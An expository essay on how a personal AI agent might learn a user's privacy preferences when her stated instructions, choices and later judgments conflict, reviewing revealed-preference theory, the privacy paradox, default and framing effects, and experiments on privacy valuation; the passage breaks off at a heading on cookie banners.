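# Learning what a person wants when their words, choices and considered judgment disagree

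## Three sources of evidence about what a person wants

A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one user with access to that user's data and accounts. To act well, it needs a model of what the user wants, which it can build from what the user says, what they choose, and what they approve of after thinking it over. These sources often conflict. Economists and philosophers argued about which to rely on long before such agents existed, and privacy researchers have gathered much of the evidence on how far the sources differ.

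Suppose a user, Ruth, tells her agent to keep her health data private. Over the next few weeks, she accepts every data-sharing prompt from the apps on her phone. She lets a running app show her heart rate to her running club, a sleep tracker pass her records to its "partners", and a pharmacy app link her prescriptions to a loyalty card. A month later, before another prompt arrives, she looks over what she has shared and tells the agent that the running club is fine but that she regrets the other two.

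Ruth's instruction is a *stated preference*, which is what a person says they want in a survey answer, a setting or an instruction. Her acceptances are evidence of *revealed preference*, which is what a person's choices, taken at face value, suggest they want. Her verdict a month later comes closest to *reflective endorsement*, which is what a person approves of after considering it with relevant information and time. Some studies call this an "ideal" or "reflective" preference.

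The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) quotes a demanding version of the last idea from the philosopher Richard Arneson. A person's "ideally considered preferences" are the ones she would have after thorough deliberation, with all the pertinent information, in a calm mood and with no errors of reasoning. Nobody is ever quite in that state, and the entry points out that there is no easy way to work out from someone's actual preferences what she would want if she were. Ruth's regret is a rough stand-in for those preferences. Like her instruction, it reaches the agent as words, but she expressed it after seeing the list of what she had shared. Even so, she may simply have been reacting to an alarming news story she read that morning.

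Ruth may not have contradicted herself. Philosophers and economists treat a preference as a comparison, in which a person prefers X to Y. "Keep my health data private" leaves out the Y. Each prompt supplied one (the club's leaderboard, the loyalty points), and she may not have had that trade in mind when she gave the instruction.

### Why economists came to trust choices

Economists once explained choice by saying that a person prefers X to Y because X gives her more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately and that social scientists should use only rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed to define preference in terms of choice, without referring to mental states. In the simplest version of the definition, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she picks X from some set of options that also contains Y.

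The theory can only derive a coherent ranking from choices that are consistent. The usual condition is the weak axiom of revealed preference: someone who picks X when Y is available must not pick Y over X from any other set that contains both. Sensible people break this condition, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A guest stays at a friend's house for tea rather than go home, but on the next visit, when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, he goes home. He likes tea as much as before, but the offer of cocaine has changed what he expects of the evening.

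Most economists did not follow Samuelson in removing the mental side of preference, and he may have dropped the idea too. But the view that choices are better evidence than words lasted. *Economics and the Use of Subjective Testimony* (Easterlin, 2004) quotes Victor Fuchs, a president of the American Economic Association, on the creed that "what people do is more relevant than what they say". It also quotes the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey, who remarked that proposing to settle a disputed point with a questionnaire could make an audience of economists laugh out loud.

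Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, looked for the scientific basis of economists' hostility to asking people what they expect, and found it "meager". A 1946 critique of interviews with businessmen contributed to that hostility, as did studies in the 1950s and early 1960s in which what people said about their household finances did little to predict what they bought. In 1966 F. Thomas Juster showed that consumers' purchases are easier to predict from a numerical probability of buying than from a yes-or-no intention, which suggests that the questions were partly at fault. Economists took about 25 years to act on his finding.

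There is a better argument for distrusting what people say, at least about money. According to Lusk's *Hypothetical bias*, the standard finding is that people say in surveys they would pay about 2.5 times what they pay when the money is real. Survey answers are easy to give because they commit the speaker to nothing. Ruth's instruction was easy to give for the same reason, since she didn't have to give up the leaderboard or any loyalty points.

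But choices are also imperfect evidence, because they depend on what a person expects to happen as well as what she wants. Manski illustrates this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a division of a sum of money and a responder either accepts it or leaves both players with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have interpreted this as a preference for fairness. Manski works out the best offer for six hypothetical proposers, combining two aims (maximising their own payoff, or caring equally about both payoffs) with three sets of beliefs about which offers the responder will accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, but two of those four care only about their own payoff and offer half because they expect a lower offer to be rejected too often. An observer who sees only the offers cannot tell the selfish proposers from the fair ones.

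Ruth's acceptance of the sleep tracker's prompt is ambiguous in the same way. It could equally mean that she does not mind who holds her sleep records or that she minds a great deal but took "partners" to mean the company that runs the tracker's servers. Manski's remedy is to ask people what they expect and combine their answers with their choices, and large economic surveys have increasingly done so since the 1990s. Some researchers also ask about behaviour. VoxEU's *Reported preference versus revealed preference* describes household finance economists who ask people how they would act in hypothetical situations because data on their actual behaviour are missing or unsuitable.

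Even a perfect reading of Ruth's choices would not by itself show what is in her best interest. Standard welfare economics, as Dalton and Ghosal describe it, assumes that the preferences a person's choices reveal are the same as those that represent her best interest. An agent that accepts a fourth prompt for Ruth because she accepted the first three makes the same assumption. But Dalton and Ghosal point to considerable evidence that people systematically act against their own interest in many situations.

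### The privacy paradox, frames and contexts

The *privacy paradox* is the reported gap between people's stated concern for privacy and their readiness to give data away. Researchers disagree about whether it is a paradox at all. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, argues that people who value privacy still give data away because they are uncertain what will happen to it.

Part of the dispute is about how much the presentation of a choice affects what a person picks. A *frame* is any feature of how a choice is presented that leaves the options and their consequences unchanged, such as the order of names on a ballot or the amount of advertising for each product on a shelf. The textbook model of choice starts from a set of alternatives, A. Salant and Rubinstein's *(A, f)* (2008) adds a frame, f, so that what a person picks depends on the pair (A, f).

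The frame that comes up most often in privacy research is the *default*, the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. One of Salant and Rubinstein's examples shows why defaults make trouble for an observer. Let u(x) be how much a person values option x, and let β(x) be an extra pull that x has only when it is the default. The person keeps the default x as long as

$$u(x) + \beta(x) \ge u(a)$$

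for every other option a, and otherwise takes whichever option has the highest u. Suppose that sharing is the default and that Ruth leaves it alone. She may value sharing more than privacy, or she may value privacy more and the pull β may have covered the difference. Her choice is the same in both cases. To separate them, someone has to change the default and watch what she does.

The broader term *context effect* covers any change in choice caused by the surroundings of the decision, such as order, salience or setting. Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein attribute such effects to uncertainty in their 2015 review, *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information*. People who do not know what a disclosure will lead to, or how much they would mind, look around for cues, so their privacy choices change with how the options are presented.

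Some features of a setting are more than frames. Salant and Rubinstein warn that some accompanying information is relevant to a rational choice. A matchmaker who would pair a man with one woman but not another is not showing a framing effect, because the two matches are different outcomes. For privacy, we therefore need an account of which features of a situation make a real difference. The best-known candidate is *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting in which the information was shared. The theory describes any flow by five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is passed on (for example, in confidence or for sale).

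Ruth's verdict makes sense on this account. Her heart rate going to her running club and her prescriptions going to a loyalty scheme differ in recipient, type and probably terms, so she can consistently want one flow and reject the other. The colour of the accept button changes none of the five parameters, so it counts as a frame. The word "context" is therefore awkward in this literature, because in "context effect" it usually means something an agent should try to discount, while in "contextual integrity" it means part of what the user cares about. An agent that averaged over both kinds of context would miss the distinction Ruth made between her club and her pharmacy.

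### How a system learns preferences

*Preference learning* means using someone's choices, ratings, words or corrections to fit a model of what they want. A system records behaviour, such as the user picking one answer over another, clicking a link, giving an instruction or undoing something the system had done. It then adjusts the model until it predicts that behaviour well, and uses the model to decide what to do next.

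A version for privacy comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, a position paper that proposes a design. They suppose that the user has a hidden function R(C, a), the value to her of the agent taking action a in context C, where C records the five parameters of contextual integrity. The agent starts with many candidate functions and a probability for each. Explicit feedback includes commands ("do not use my location") and selections between two options on offer. Implicit feedback includes rewording a query to make it vaguer, ignoring a certain type of suggestion, and the permissions the user has already set for other apps. After each piece of feedback f the agent updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule,

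$$P(R \mid H, f) \propto P(f \mid R, C)\, P(R \mid H),$$

where H is the history so far. It then takes the action with the highest expected value.

The agent's estimate can depend heavily on the term P(f | R, C), the probability that a user with preferences R would behave this way. This term contains the *error model*, the learner's assumption about how a person's behaviour departs from what they want. As an invented example, suppose Ruth's agent starts out considering it equally likely that she is relaxed or guarded about health data, and treats each time she accepts a prompt as independent evidence. If its designers assume that relaxed people accept nine times in ten and guarded people twice in ten, three acceptances leave the agent 99% sure that she is relaxed. Now suppose the accept button fills half the screen and the refusal sits two menus down, so the designers assume that guarded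 people accept eight times in ten. The same three acceptances then leave the agent only 59% sure.

An agent also needs an error model for what people say. An answer can count as behaviour, like a click, or as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both readings. The scheme of Zhang and colleagues is closer to the behavioural reading, since it updates on both a command and a reworded query as noisy signals of R. It also assumes that R exists. Some psychologists and decision researchers hold instead that people construct their overall preferences when asked, influenced by how the question is put. If they are right about Ruth and her sleep data, more observations will not bring the agent closer to her real preference, because she did not have one until the prompt appeared.

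### What a personal agent can observe

The pharmacy has a record of Ruth's acceptance, but not of the instruction she gave her agent beforehand or her regret a month later. It also cannot compare what she accepted there with what she accepted in the running app. The agent can have all of this information, so it is the only party in the case besides Ruth that could notice that her words, choices and later judgment conflict, and it can ask her about it.

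Xu and Li (2026) point out in *From Fragmentation to Integration* that existing privacy controls mostly cover only one app or one type of permission. They describe a user who switches off location access for every social media app but then reveals where she is by posting about her neighbourhood or school, which a permission setting can't prevent. An agent that works across apps and keeps a lasting memory could connect the setting with the post.

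Memory also lets an agent track a person's changes of mind. In one of Xu and Li's storyboards, Peter posted many pictures as a teenager and now prefers to post less. An agent checks in with him from time to time and, when his preferences have changed, adjusts what he shared in the past as far as it can. Xu and Li showed nine such concepts to 116 people in the United States. The three highest-ranked, including Peter's, all manage data after the user has shared it. These are stated preferences about storyboards, so they are weak evidence of what people would do with a working agent, but they do suggest that regret like Ruth's is familiar.

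This access puts Ruth's privacy at risk, because the agent also receives her health data. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent's memory is a long record of a person's life and that attackers can try to trick the agent into revealing it.

### Why privacy is a useful test, and its limit

Privacy preferences are hard to learn from choices for several reasons. The consequences of sharing data come late and are hard to foresee. Companies collect and use data mostly out of sight, and many of the harms, such as strangers knowing one's life history, are intangible. Acquisti and colleagues cite a survey in which 62% of respondents wrongly believed that if a site had a privacy policy, it could not share their information without permission. Someone who believes this may accept a prompt while expecting the opposite of what follows, which is an acute case of Manski's problem.

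Prices are also rare. Samuelson's method requires a record of what a person buys as prices and budgets vary. According to Cofone, what users really give up in exchange for many digital services is personal data, but nobody sees a price for it. Acquisti and colleagues compare a search query to a sale in which the user reveals her interests and receives results, though few people think of it as a transaction.

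The party that wants the data usually designs the choice about sharing it. Between 2005 and 2014, Facebook changed its default settings to expose more types of profile information to larger audiences unless users overrode them. A user who keeps the defaults may not realize she is disclosing anything, whereas a shopper knows she is buying something even when the shop arranges its shelves to sell.

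The same features limit how far the findings generalize. A person who buys the same coffee every morning knows the price, tastes the result within minutes and can go elsewhere tomorrow. She has had many chances to correct her choice, so an agent that reorders her coffee from past purchases has much better evidence of what she wants than one that answers health-data prompts from past acceptances. Differences in how people value privacy and other goods also support this limit. *Willingness to accept* is the least money a person would take to give something up, and *willingness to pay* is the most they would pay to obtain it. For most goods the first exceeds the second, typically by a factor of 2.92. In an experiment that Cofone reports, the factor for keeping personal information from becoming public was 5.47, so valuations of privacy depend unusually heavily on how the question is framed.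 These figures compare privacy with goods in general, however, and the difference between privacy and familiar, repeated purchases could be larger or smaller.

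## Studies that compare privacy attitudes with privacy behaviour

The most direct way to study the privacy paradox is to ask people how much they care about privacy and then observe what personal information they disclose. Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt (2001) did this in Berlin in December 2000, using an online shop they had built for the study, and reported the results in *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce*.

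### Asking first and watching afterwards

In one study, 206 volunteers, nearly all students, came to a university laboratory to browse a shop that sold compact cameras and winter jackets. Buyers would spend their own money, though one in ten would win a 60% discount. Before shopping, the volunteers filled in a questionnaire that asked, among other things, which types of personal data they would reveal online. They then signed one of two privacy statements. One listed their rights under EU law and described the recipient of the data as a reputable European company. Under the other, harsher one, the data would go to an anonymous recipient for unknown uses.

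Inside the shop, an animated assistant called Luci first showed shoppers a form for their home address. The page gave no reason for the request, and a second button let them skip it. Luci could then ask 56 multiple-choice questions. Some concerned the product, such as how strong a zoom the shopper wanted. Others were personal, such as why she took photographs or how photogenic or conceited she thought she was. Every question had a "no answer" button, and Luci could recommend products after any number of answers.

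Spiekermann and her colleagues used the questionnaire to sort the 171 shoppers in the analysis into four groups, from the "marginally concerned" (24%) to the "privacy fundamentalists" (30%). Of the two groups in between, one worried mainly about revealing their identity and the other about profiles of their interests, hobbies and health. On average the shoppers answered 85.8% of Luci's questions. The fundamentalists answered 86%, ten percentage points less than the marginally concerned. About a quarter of the fundamentalists volunteered a home address. Which privacy statement people had signed made no significant difference.

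Many of the questions were harmless, which makes the 86% less alarming. But in an earlier test, other participants had rated 32% of the camera questions and 39% of the jacket questions as rather illegitimate. Even if the fundamentalists had refused only questions from this group, they would still have answered more than half of them. The researchers did encourage answers by telling everyone that the search engine would not work properly without truthful ones, though they added that they preferred a refusal to a lie.

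Later studies tested whether people would pay for privacy. In *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, Solove (2021) describes an experiment by Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch in which people could buy a DVD from either of two shops. One charged a euro less but asked for the buyer's date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked only for a year of birth and a favourite colour. Although 95% of participants had said they were interested in protecting their personal information, nearly all chose the cheaper shop. The euro may have been worth more to them than the data. But when the two shops charged the same, as Cofone notes, buyers showed no preference between them, which is harder to explain as a trade of data for money.

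The pattern also appears when people only state their preferences and don't have to act on them. Strahilevitz and Kugler, whose survey Solove also reports, asked people about Gmail's automated scanning of emails. The average respondent rated it 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35% said they would pay anything for a service without it, and the median amount among those who would was $15 a year. People can apparently condemn a practice and, a few questions later, say they would pay little or nothing to avoid it.

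Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, compared what students said about privacy with what they did when small features of a sign-up process changed. The experiment, first circulated as a working paper in 2017, used a giveaway of Bitcoin to all 4,494 undergraduates at MIT. When the researchers offered a pizza in return for friends' email addresses, far fewer students protected their friends' privacy. The researchers also randomised the order of the featured digital wallets. The small effort of looking further down the list affected which wallet students adopted, often in sharp contrast with their stated privacy preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information also made students more willing to give up private data, and more information about the trade-offs did not make them act more in line with what they had said.

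Students who gave up a friend's address for a pizza may have placed a low value on privacy, or at least on their friends' privacy. The wallet result is harder to explain this way, because students' choices varied with the order in which they saw the wallets. They all had the same options, and because the order was random, the groups had the same preferences on average. However, Bitcoin was a new product, so many students may not have had firm views about wallets for the order to override.

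### How well concern predicts disclosure

People who say they worry about privacy can share less than others and still share more than their words suggest. On Luci's address form, 27 of the 42 marginally concerned shoppers (64%) left an address, against 13 of the 50 fundamentalists (26%), counting both versions of the privacy statement together. The second figure is surprisingly high for people who had described themselves as so guarded, but the questionnaire answers would still have helped predict which shoppers would leave an address.

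*Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, 2017) combined 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants, and also found mixed results. Concern about privacy did not predict whether people used social networks, which is consistent with the privacy paradox. But concerned people were less likely to use online services, shared less information and took more protective measures. Whether someone joins a social network is a crude measure of concern, because people often join to be with friends, and a worried person can join and then post very little.

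A later meta-analysis by Yu and colleagues (2020) concluded that the paradox does exist. Dienlin and Sun (2021) dispute this in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, pointing to implausible results and faulty logic in the hypothesis tests. One of their objections is that Yu and colleagues relied only on the direct effect of concern on disclosure. If concern makes people intend to share less, and they then share less as a result, a statistical model that includes intention may show a direct effect of concern near zero, even though concern led to the drop in sharing. This is because most of the effect runs through intention. Measurement also matters, and Steudner's *Disclosure Decision Making* includes a meta-analysis of how the effects of concern and risk on behaviour vary in size with the way they are measured.

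A correlation across people also gives a personal agent only part of the information it needs. The agent has one user, and it would help to know whether she shares less when she is more worried than usual. Cautious people might consistently share less than careless ones even if nobody's sharing changes with their worries from week to week. To find out, researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly and compare each person with herself.

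### Solove's two camps and his own answer

Solove sorts the usual responses to the privacy paradox into two groups. Commentators who make what he calls the "behavior valuation argument" judge how much people value privacy by their choices. They say that people who trade their data for small rewards must put a low value on it, and that lawmakers who respond to these people's complaints are responding to inflated ones. Those who make the "behavior distortion argument" say that biases, framing, manipulation and ignorance push people into choices that do not match what they want, and that the law should remove these distortions.

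Solove thinks there is no conflict between attitudes and behaviour for either camp to explain. Attitudes to privacy are general views about its value, while the behaviour in the studies is a decision about the risk of sharing particular data in a particular setting. He calls it "a leap in logic" to infer how much someone values privacy in general from such a decision. Someone who shares data also doesn't give up all her privacy, because other protections can remain. Solove expects little from removing distortions, because even a perfectly rational person couldn't keep track of how thousands of organisations will combine her data over the years. He therefore regards resignation as a reasonable response.

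Solove's argument works well against anyone who compares "I value privacy" with an answer about camera zooms, but it is weaker where the attitude and the choice concern the same thing. The Berlin questionnaire asked about revealing identifying details, and a quarter of the most guarded group then typed in their home addresses. Solove also reports a finding by Acquisti and Grossklags that 87.5% of people with high concerns about the collection of details such as their name and address had signed up for a loyalty card under their real details. Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti (2023), in *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?*, cite further cases, including one in which specific attitudes to app privacy did not predict which apps people downloaded. Such gaps remain even when they can be explained, though Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti add that part of the disagreement is about the word "paradox", which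 can mean either a real contradiction or an apparent one.

### Temptation or uncertainty

Temptation is a common explanation for why people who value privacy give their data away. People give too much weight to whatever is immediate, so a reward now outweighs a harm later. Cofone instead proposes that people are uncertain about the harm, an explanation that involves no failure of self-control.

Someone who is unsure how risky it is to wait can look as if they are giving in to temptation. In an invented example with sums from Cofone's article, a company offers Ruth $100 today or $150 in a year. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the company will collapse within weeks and a 60% chance that it is sound. The later payment is worth $90 to her on average, so she takes the $100. If both payments were three months later, any collapse would come before either of them. The $100 would then be worth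 $60 to her on average and the $150 would be worth $90, so she would wait. Neither choice is a mistake, but to an observer she looks like someone who plans to be patient and gives in when she can have the money immediately.

Cofone tells the two explanations apart by looking at what people will pay for. People who know that they give in to temptation will pay to commit themselves in advance, like a gambler who leaves his credit cards at home, while those who lack information will pay to keep their options open until they have it.

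In the experiment, 357 people in the United States completed an online survey and then chose between two Starbucks vouchers. If they took the $7 voucher, their name and favourite drink would appear on a promotional website, while the $5 voucher kept both private. They could choose at once or wait a week for an email with more details about the website, and the vouchers arrived on the same later date either way. Both vouchers were worth a dollar less for people in one group if they waited, and for people in another group if they decided at once.

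| Condition | Private voucher now | Public voucher now | Decide later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (119 people) | 25.2% | 52.9% | 21.8% |
| Waiting costs $1 (118 people) | 20.3% | 65.3% | 14.4% |
| Deciding now costs $1 (120 people) | 10.0% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

Cofone concludes that people value flexibility more than commitment, mainly because of the jump to 60.8%, but waiting also paid a dollar more in that group, so someone with no interest in flexibility would have waited too. The choices of people who gave up money are more informative. Seventeen paid a dollar to wait and twelve paid a dollar to lock in the private voucher, a difference that chance could easily produce. Another 35 paid a dollar to take the public voucher at once, which can't have been a defence against the temptation to disclose. They probably wanted to get the decision over with, and some of the twelve may have felt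 the same. The experiment therefore gives little sign of temptation, but temptation also had little chance to arise, because nobody could get a voucher at the moment of choosing. The support for uncertainty is modest, since about one person in seven thought that waiting for more information was worth a dollar.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) found that people shared less data when the risk was vaguer, the opposite of what we would expect if people give data away because the risk is vague. The study offered 610 people a standard basket of goods worth 20 coins or a basket worth 35 coins that an AI system had personalised with their data. If the data leaked, a seller's pricing algorithm would later charge them 30 coins more. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%. In a neutral version,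 participants also handed over their data, but the surcharge depended on a lottery with the same odds rather than on a leak.

When people knew the risk was 30%, about half chose the personalised basket in both the leak and lottery versions. When they were given a vague range instead, 56% chose it in the lottery version, compared with 42% when a leak would expose their answers to questions about their preferences and 34% when it would expose their gender, age and income. Nobody had a reason to refuse it based on average winnings, which were the same for both baskets even at a 50% risk.

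The two experiments may be compatible. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the vague range made participants pessimistic about the odds. Those participants had read an explicit warning that put a price on the risk, and had passed a comprehension test on it. A phone prompt may not mention any risk, and people can easily treat an unmentioned risk as zero. In any case, sharing fell from about half to about a third when participants knew less about the odds, so their choices reflected what they believed as well as what they valued, much as the offers did in Manski's ultimatum game.

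Erlei and colleagues also asked for bids on a label that would rule out leaks in a second round. The average bid was close to 15 coins, the full advantage of the personalised basket. People bid about as much in the lottery version to avoid an ordinary surcharge, so the bids mostly reflect a dislike of losing money rather than an unusual willingness to pay for privacy.

### People who dismiss privacy and protect it anyway

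Colnago and colleagues looked for the opposite mismatch, in which people report protecting their privacy but take a dismissive view of it. They first asked 60 people what they did to protect their privacy or to control what others could learn about them, and drew up a list of 77 behaviours, such as hiding one's online status or lowering one's voice. They then asked 255 people about ten of these behaviours each. Three days later, 73 of those people rated 45 statements about privacy, including "My life is an open book". At least one mismatch appeared in the answers of 52 of the 73 (71%).

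The threshold was very low, since a single dismissive answer could meet it, and the behaviour was self-reported. The researchers suggested to participants with general mismatches that they might not be particularly concerned about privacy, and about two thirds disagreed. Excluding those who disagreed lowers the share with a mismatch to 27%.

The participants' explanations are more useful than the percentages. The most common one, given for 43% of the general mismatches, was that the protective behaviour had reduced their concern. One participant did not worry about people seeing their information because of all the settings they had in place. If an agent loosened those settings because the participant wasn't worried, it would remove the reason they weren't worried. Others were relaxed about privacy in general but took precautions in particular situations, such as avoiding public wifi for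 banking.

One participant used a second email address just to stay organised, but an agent learning from behaviour alone could easily mistake this for caution about privacy. Another, who claimed to have nothing to hide, wanted time alone without having to answer to anyone, which many scholars would call a wish for privacy. Since people's words can understate their concern as well as overstate it, an agent could not correct for the difference by reducing the weight of every stated worry by a fixed amount.

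### Which side is mistaken

Adjerid, Peer and Acquisti, writing in the LSE Business Review, describe experiments in which people overestimated how much real differences in privacy protection would affect their choices and underestimated the effect of differences that were only perceived. Participants answered two surveys in a row. Some had strong protection in the first survey and others had weak protection, but everyone had the same moderate protection in the second, which felt like a loss to those who had started with strong protection and a gain to the others.

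This makes people's words a poor predictor of their behaviour, but the words may still describe what they want accurately. For example, if someone says she will leave a party at ten and stays until two, her prediction was wrong, but we can't tell from when she left whether staying was a mistake.

A comparison of attitudes with behaviour has the same limit. It can show that the two differ, but it includes no further evidence to check either one against. A fundamentalist who gave Luci her home address may have reported more worry than she felt because of how the questionnaire was written or presented. She may have wanted to keep her address private and typed it in out of habit, because there was a box for it. Or she may have meant both, and trusted a shop in a university laboratory more than the internet at large. The questionnaire and the log would look the same in all three cases, so an agent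 with only those two records could not tell which one to correct.

An observer could get more evidence by changing how the options are presented, since even the order in which two gift cards are listed can change how many people choose the less private one. The observer could also make assumptions about how people err, or ask people again once they have seen what they gave away. Spiekermann and her colleagues asked their shoppers for their opinions after the session. Most liked the style of the conversation, and even some who had expressed privacy concerns beforehand wrote that Luci had helped them get a feel for the product. That counts a little in favour of their choices, but they were judging the conversation and could have enjoyed it while still regretting what they said.

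## Experiments that change only how a privacy choice is presented

In the Bitcoin giveaway at MIT, researchers randomized the order of the digital wallets, which let them detect an effect of presentation without knowing what the students really wanted. Other researchers have used the same method to measure the size of such effects and identify which features of a presentation matter most.

### Gift cards at a shopping mall

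For *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein ran an experiment over three weekend days at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Research assistants stood at the entrances of two women's clothing shops and offered female shoppers a gift card for completing a short decoy survey about spending money. When a shopper came out to collect her gift card, she printed her name on a receipt and the assistant addressed her by it, which made the idea of being identified more vivid. The assistants avoided words such as "privacy" and "tracked".

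The reward was one of two cards. The $10 card was anonymous, so the researchers would not link the shopper's name to what she bought with it. With the $12 card, they would link her name to her purchases. Some shoppers took a $10 card from its bin, then read about the $12 card and could swap. Others started with the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 one. Both bins were within arm's reach, so swapping took almost no effort. Two more groups started with neither card and read about both on a single sheet, which described the $10 card first for one group and the $12 card first for the other.

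| Starting position | Chose the anonymous card | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Held the anonymous $10 card | 37 of 71 | 52.1% |
| Held neither, anonymous card described first | 35 of 83 | 42.2% |
| Held neither, identified card described first | 16 of 60 | 26.7% |
| Held the identified $12 card | 6 of 62 | 9.7% |

A fifth group, included to check that shoppers were paying attention, chose between a $12 anonymous card and a $10 identified one. The anonymous card was worth more and gave more privacy, and 95.7% chose it. The study included 349 shoppers, about 8% of whom never came back for a card.

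Someone who saw only the first group would conclude that about half of shoppers would give up $2 to keep their purchases anonymous, while someone who saw only the last group would conclude that one in ten would.

Standard economic theory predicts that the two groups who started with a card will choose alike. Let u(w, p) be how much a shopper values having w dollars on her card together with privacy p. If she holds the anonymous card, she keeps it when

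$$u(10, \text{anonymous}) > u(12, \text{identified}).$$

If she holds the identified card, she swaps it under the same condition, so the card she started with should not affect her choice. Random assignment gives each group a similar mix of shoppers who care more or less about anonymity. The shares should therefore match apart from chance, but they differed by 42 percentage points.

The theory does allow a small gap between willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP). For a person with wealth w, the two amounts solve

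$$u(w + \text{WTA}, \text{identified}) = u(w, \text{anonymous})$$

$$u(w - \text{WTP}, \text{anonymous}) = u(w, \text{identified}).$$

The person in the first equation starts with both her money and her privacy, so she is slightly better off than the person in the second. If people value privacy more as they get richer, she will ask for a little more than the second person would pay. The gift card experiment rules out this explanation, because shoppers in both groups chose between $10 with anonymity and $12 without it.

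The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. A shopper holding the anonymous card is reluctant to lose her anonymity, and one holding the identified card is reluctant to lose $2. Acquisti and his colleagues also mention a suggestion from Shane Frederick, a marketing professor at Yale. People who demand a high price for their privacy may be signalling that their dignity is not for sale, and people who offer little for it may be refusing to accept that they are entitled to only partial privacy. If so, a shopper who thinks she has a right to privacy could refuse both to sell it and to buy it, and neither choice would be a mistake.

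Part of the 42-point gap may come from the order of the descriptions, because shoppers who started with a card also read about that card first. Among those who read about the anonymous card first, holding it raised the share choosing anonymity from 42.2% to 52.1%, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size. Among those who read about the identified card first, holding it lowered the share from 26.7% to 9.7%, a drop much harder to attribute to chance. The effect of order alone, 42.2% against 26.7%, falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.056).

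This experiment also produced the ratio of 5.47 between willingness to accept and willingness to pay, compared with 2.92 for ordinary goods. The researchers calculated it from the shoppers' choices, without asking them to name a price. They assumed that everyone who chose the anonymous card valued anonymity at $2 and that everyone else valued it at nothing, which gives averages of $1.04 and $0.19 in the two groups. If everyone else valued it at $1, which fits their choices equally well, the averages would be about $1.52 and $1.10, and the ratio would be 1.4. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the starting point matters, but weak evidence that it matters more for privacy than for ordinary goods.

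The shoppers' explanations would not have revealed the effect. Those who chose the $10 card gave reasons such as "Didn't want to be linked", and those who chose the $12 card mostly said it was more money. None of the shoppers quoted by Acquisti and colleagues mentioned which card they had started with. If Ruth's agent asked why she had left a setting alone, she might give an equally sensible answer without mentioning the default.

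People meet both kinds of choice online. When a loyalty scheme offers a discount for data that would otherwise stay private, the customer is selling privacy. When a browser reveals browsing habits unless the user installs slower, more private software, she is buying it. Acquisti and colleagues suggest that people who feel they have little privacy could value it less, sell it more readily and end up with even less. The experiment observed only one choice per shopper, so it can't test that idea. If the idea is right, the data Ruth has already given away would lower the value her later choices appear to place on the rest.

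### Defaults and price ranges

The mall experiment recorded only whether people would trade at a difference of $2. *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (Lin and Strulov-Shlain, 2024) examines how presentation affects the prices people name. The researchers asked 5,028 Facebook users in the United States what they would charge them and advertisers for five kinds of data: their profile page, posts, likes, lists of friends and followers, and answers to the researchers' survey.

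For each kind of data, participants chose "yes" or "no" at each price on a list. They then typed an exact figure, or, if they had refused every price, could say that they would not share at any price. A computer had already drawn a real offer between $0 and $95, and for 2% of participants, the trade would take place if the offer was at least as high as their figure. The best strategy was to be honest, because typing too low a figure risked selling for less than they wanted, and typing too high a figure risked missing a good offer.

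The researchers varied two features of the list at random. "Yes" was preselected at every price for some participants, "no" for others, and neither for the rest. The prices ran either from $0 to $50 or from $50 to $100. Participants knew that the range did not limit the offer or the figure they could type, so it gave no information about what their data was worth.

Preselecting "yes" lowered valuations by 22% compared with preselecting "no", and the lower price range lowered them by 37% compared with the higher one. These percentages are coefficients from a regression on the logarithm of the valuation, and converting them exactly gives falls of about 20% and 31%. When the researchers counted every answer above $100 as $100, the falls were about $5 and $16. In an earlier draft, Lin and Strulov-Shlain (2023) reported effects of 14–22% for the default and 37–53% for the price range, depending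 on how they treated very high answers, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction.

This experiment tested a weak kind of default, so the effect may look small beside the 42-point gap at the mall. Participants had to type a figure in any case, whereas on a real settings page the preselected answer takes effect if the user does nothing.

The lower price range also had an effect in the opposite direction, raising the share of answers that were refusals to sell at any price from 15.5% to 21.2%. Lin and Strulov-Shlain suggest that the low prices may have provoked a backlash, or that people whose price was far above the list may have refused outright to avoid working out a figure. Either way, an agent could not correct for a low price range by adding a fixed amount to every answer.

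Younger, poorer and less educated participants, and those who clicked on more Facebook advertisements, also tended to respond more to the two features combined. These groups tended to value their data less, too. A company that chooses whichever design collects the most data would therefore collect even more from the people who were already most willing to share. An agent that made the same correction for every user would correct too little for these people, although the researchers warn that the pattern may differ in other settings.

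The relative values were more orderly. With answers capped at $100, participants valued their lists of friends and followers at $65 on average and their survey answers at $42. The differences were similar when the researchers looked only at each person's first answer, so they did not arise merely because people were trying to be consistent with an arbitrary first answer. Participants also asked for more when the request covered a longer history of posts and likes. This suggests an agent could rely more on which data Ruth guards most closely than on any price she names.

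### Cookie banners in ordinary browsing

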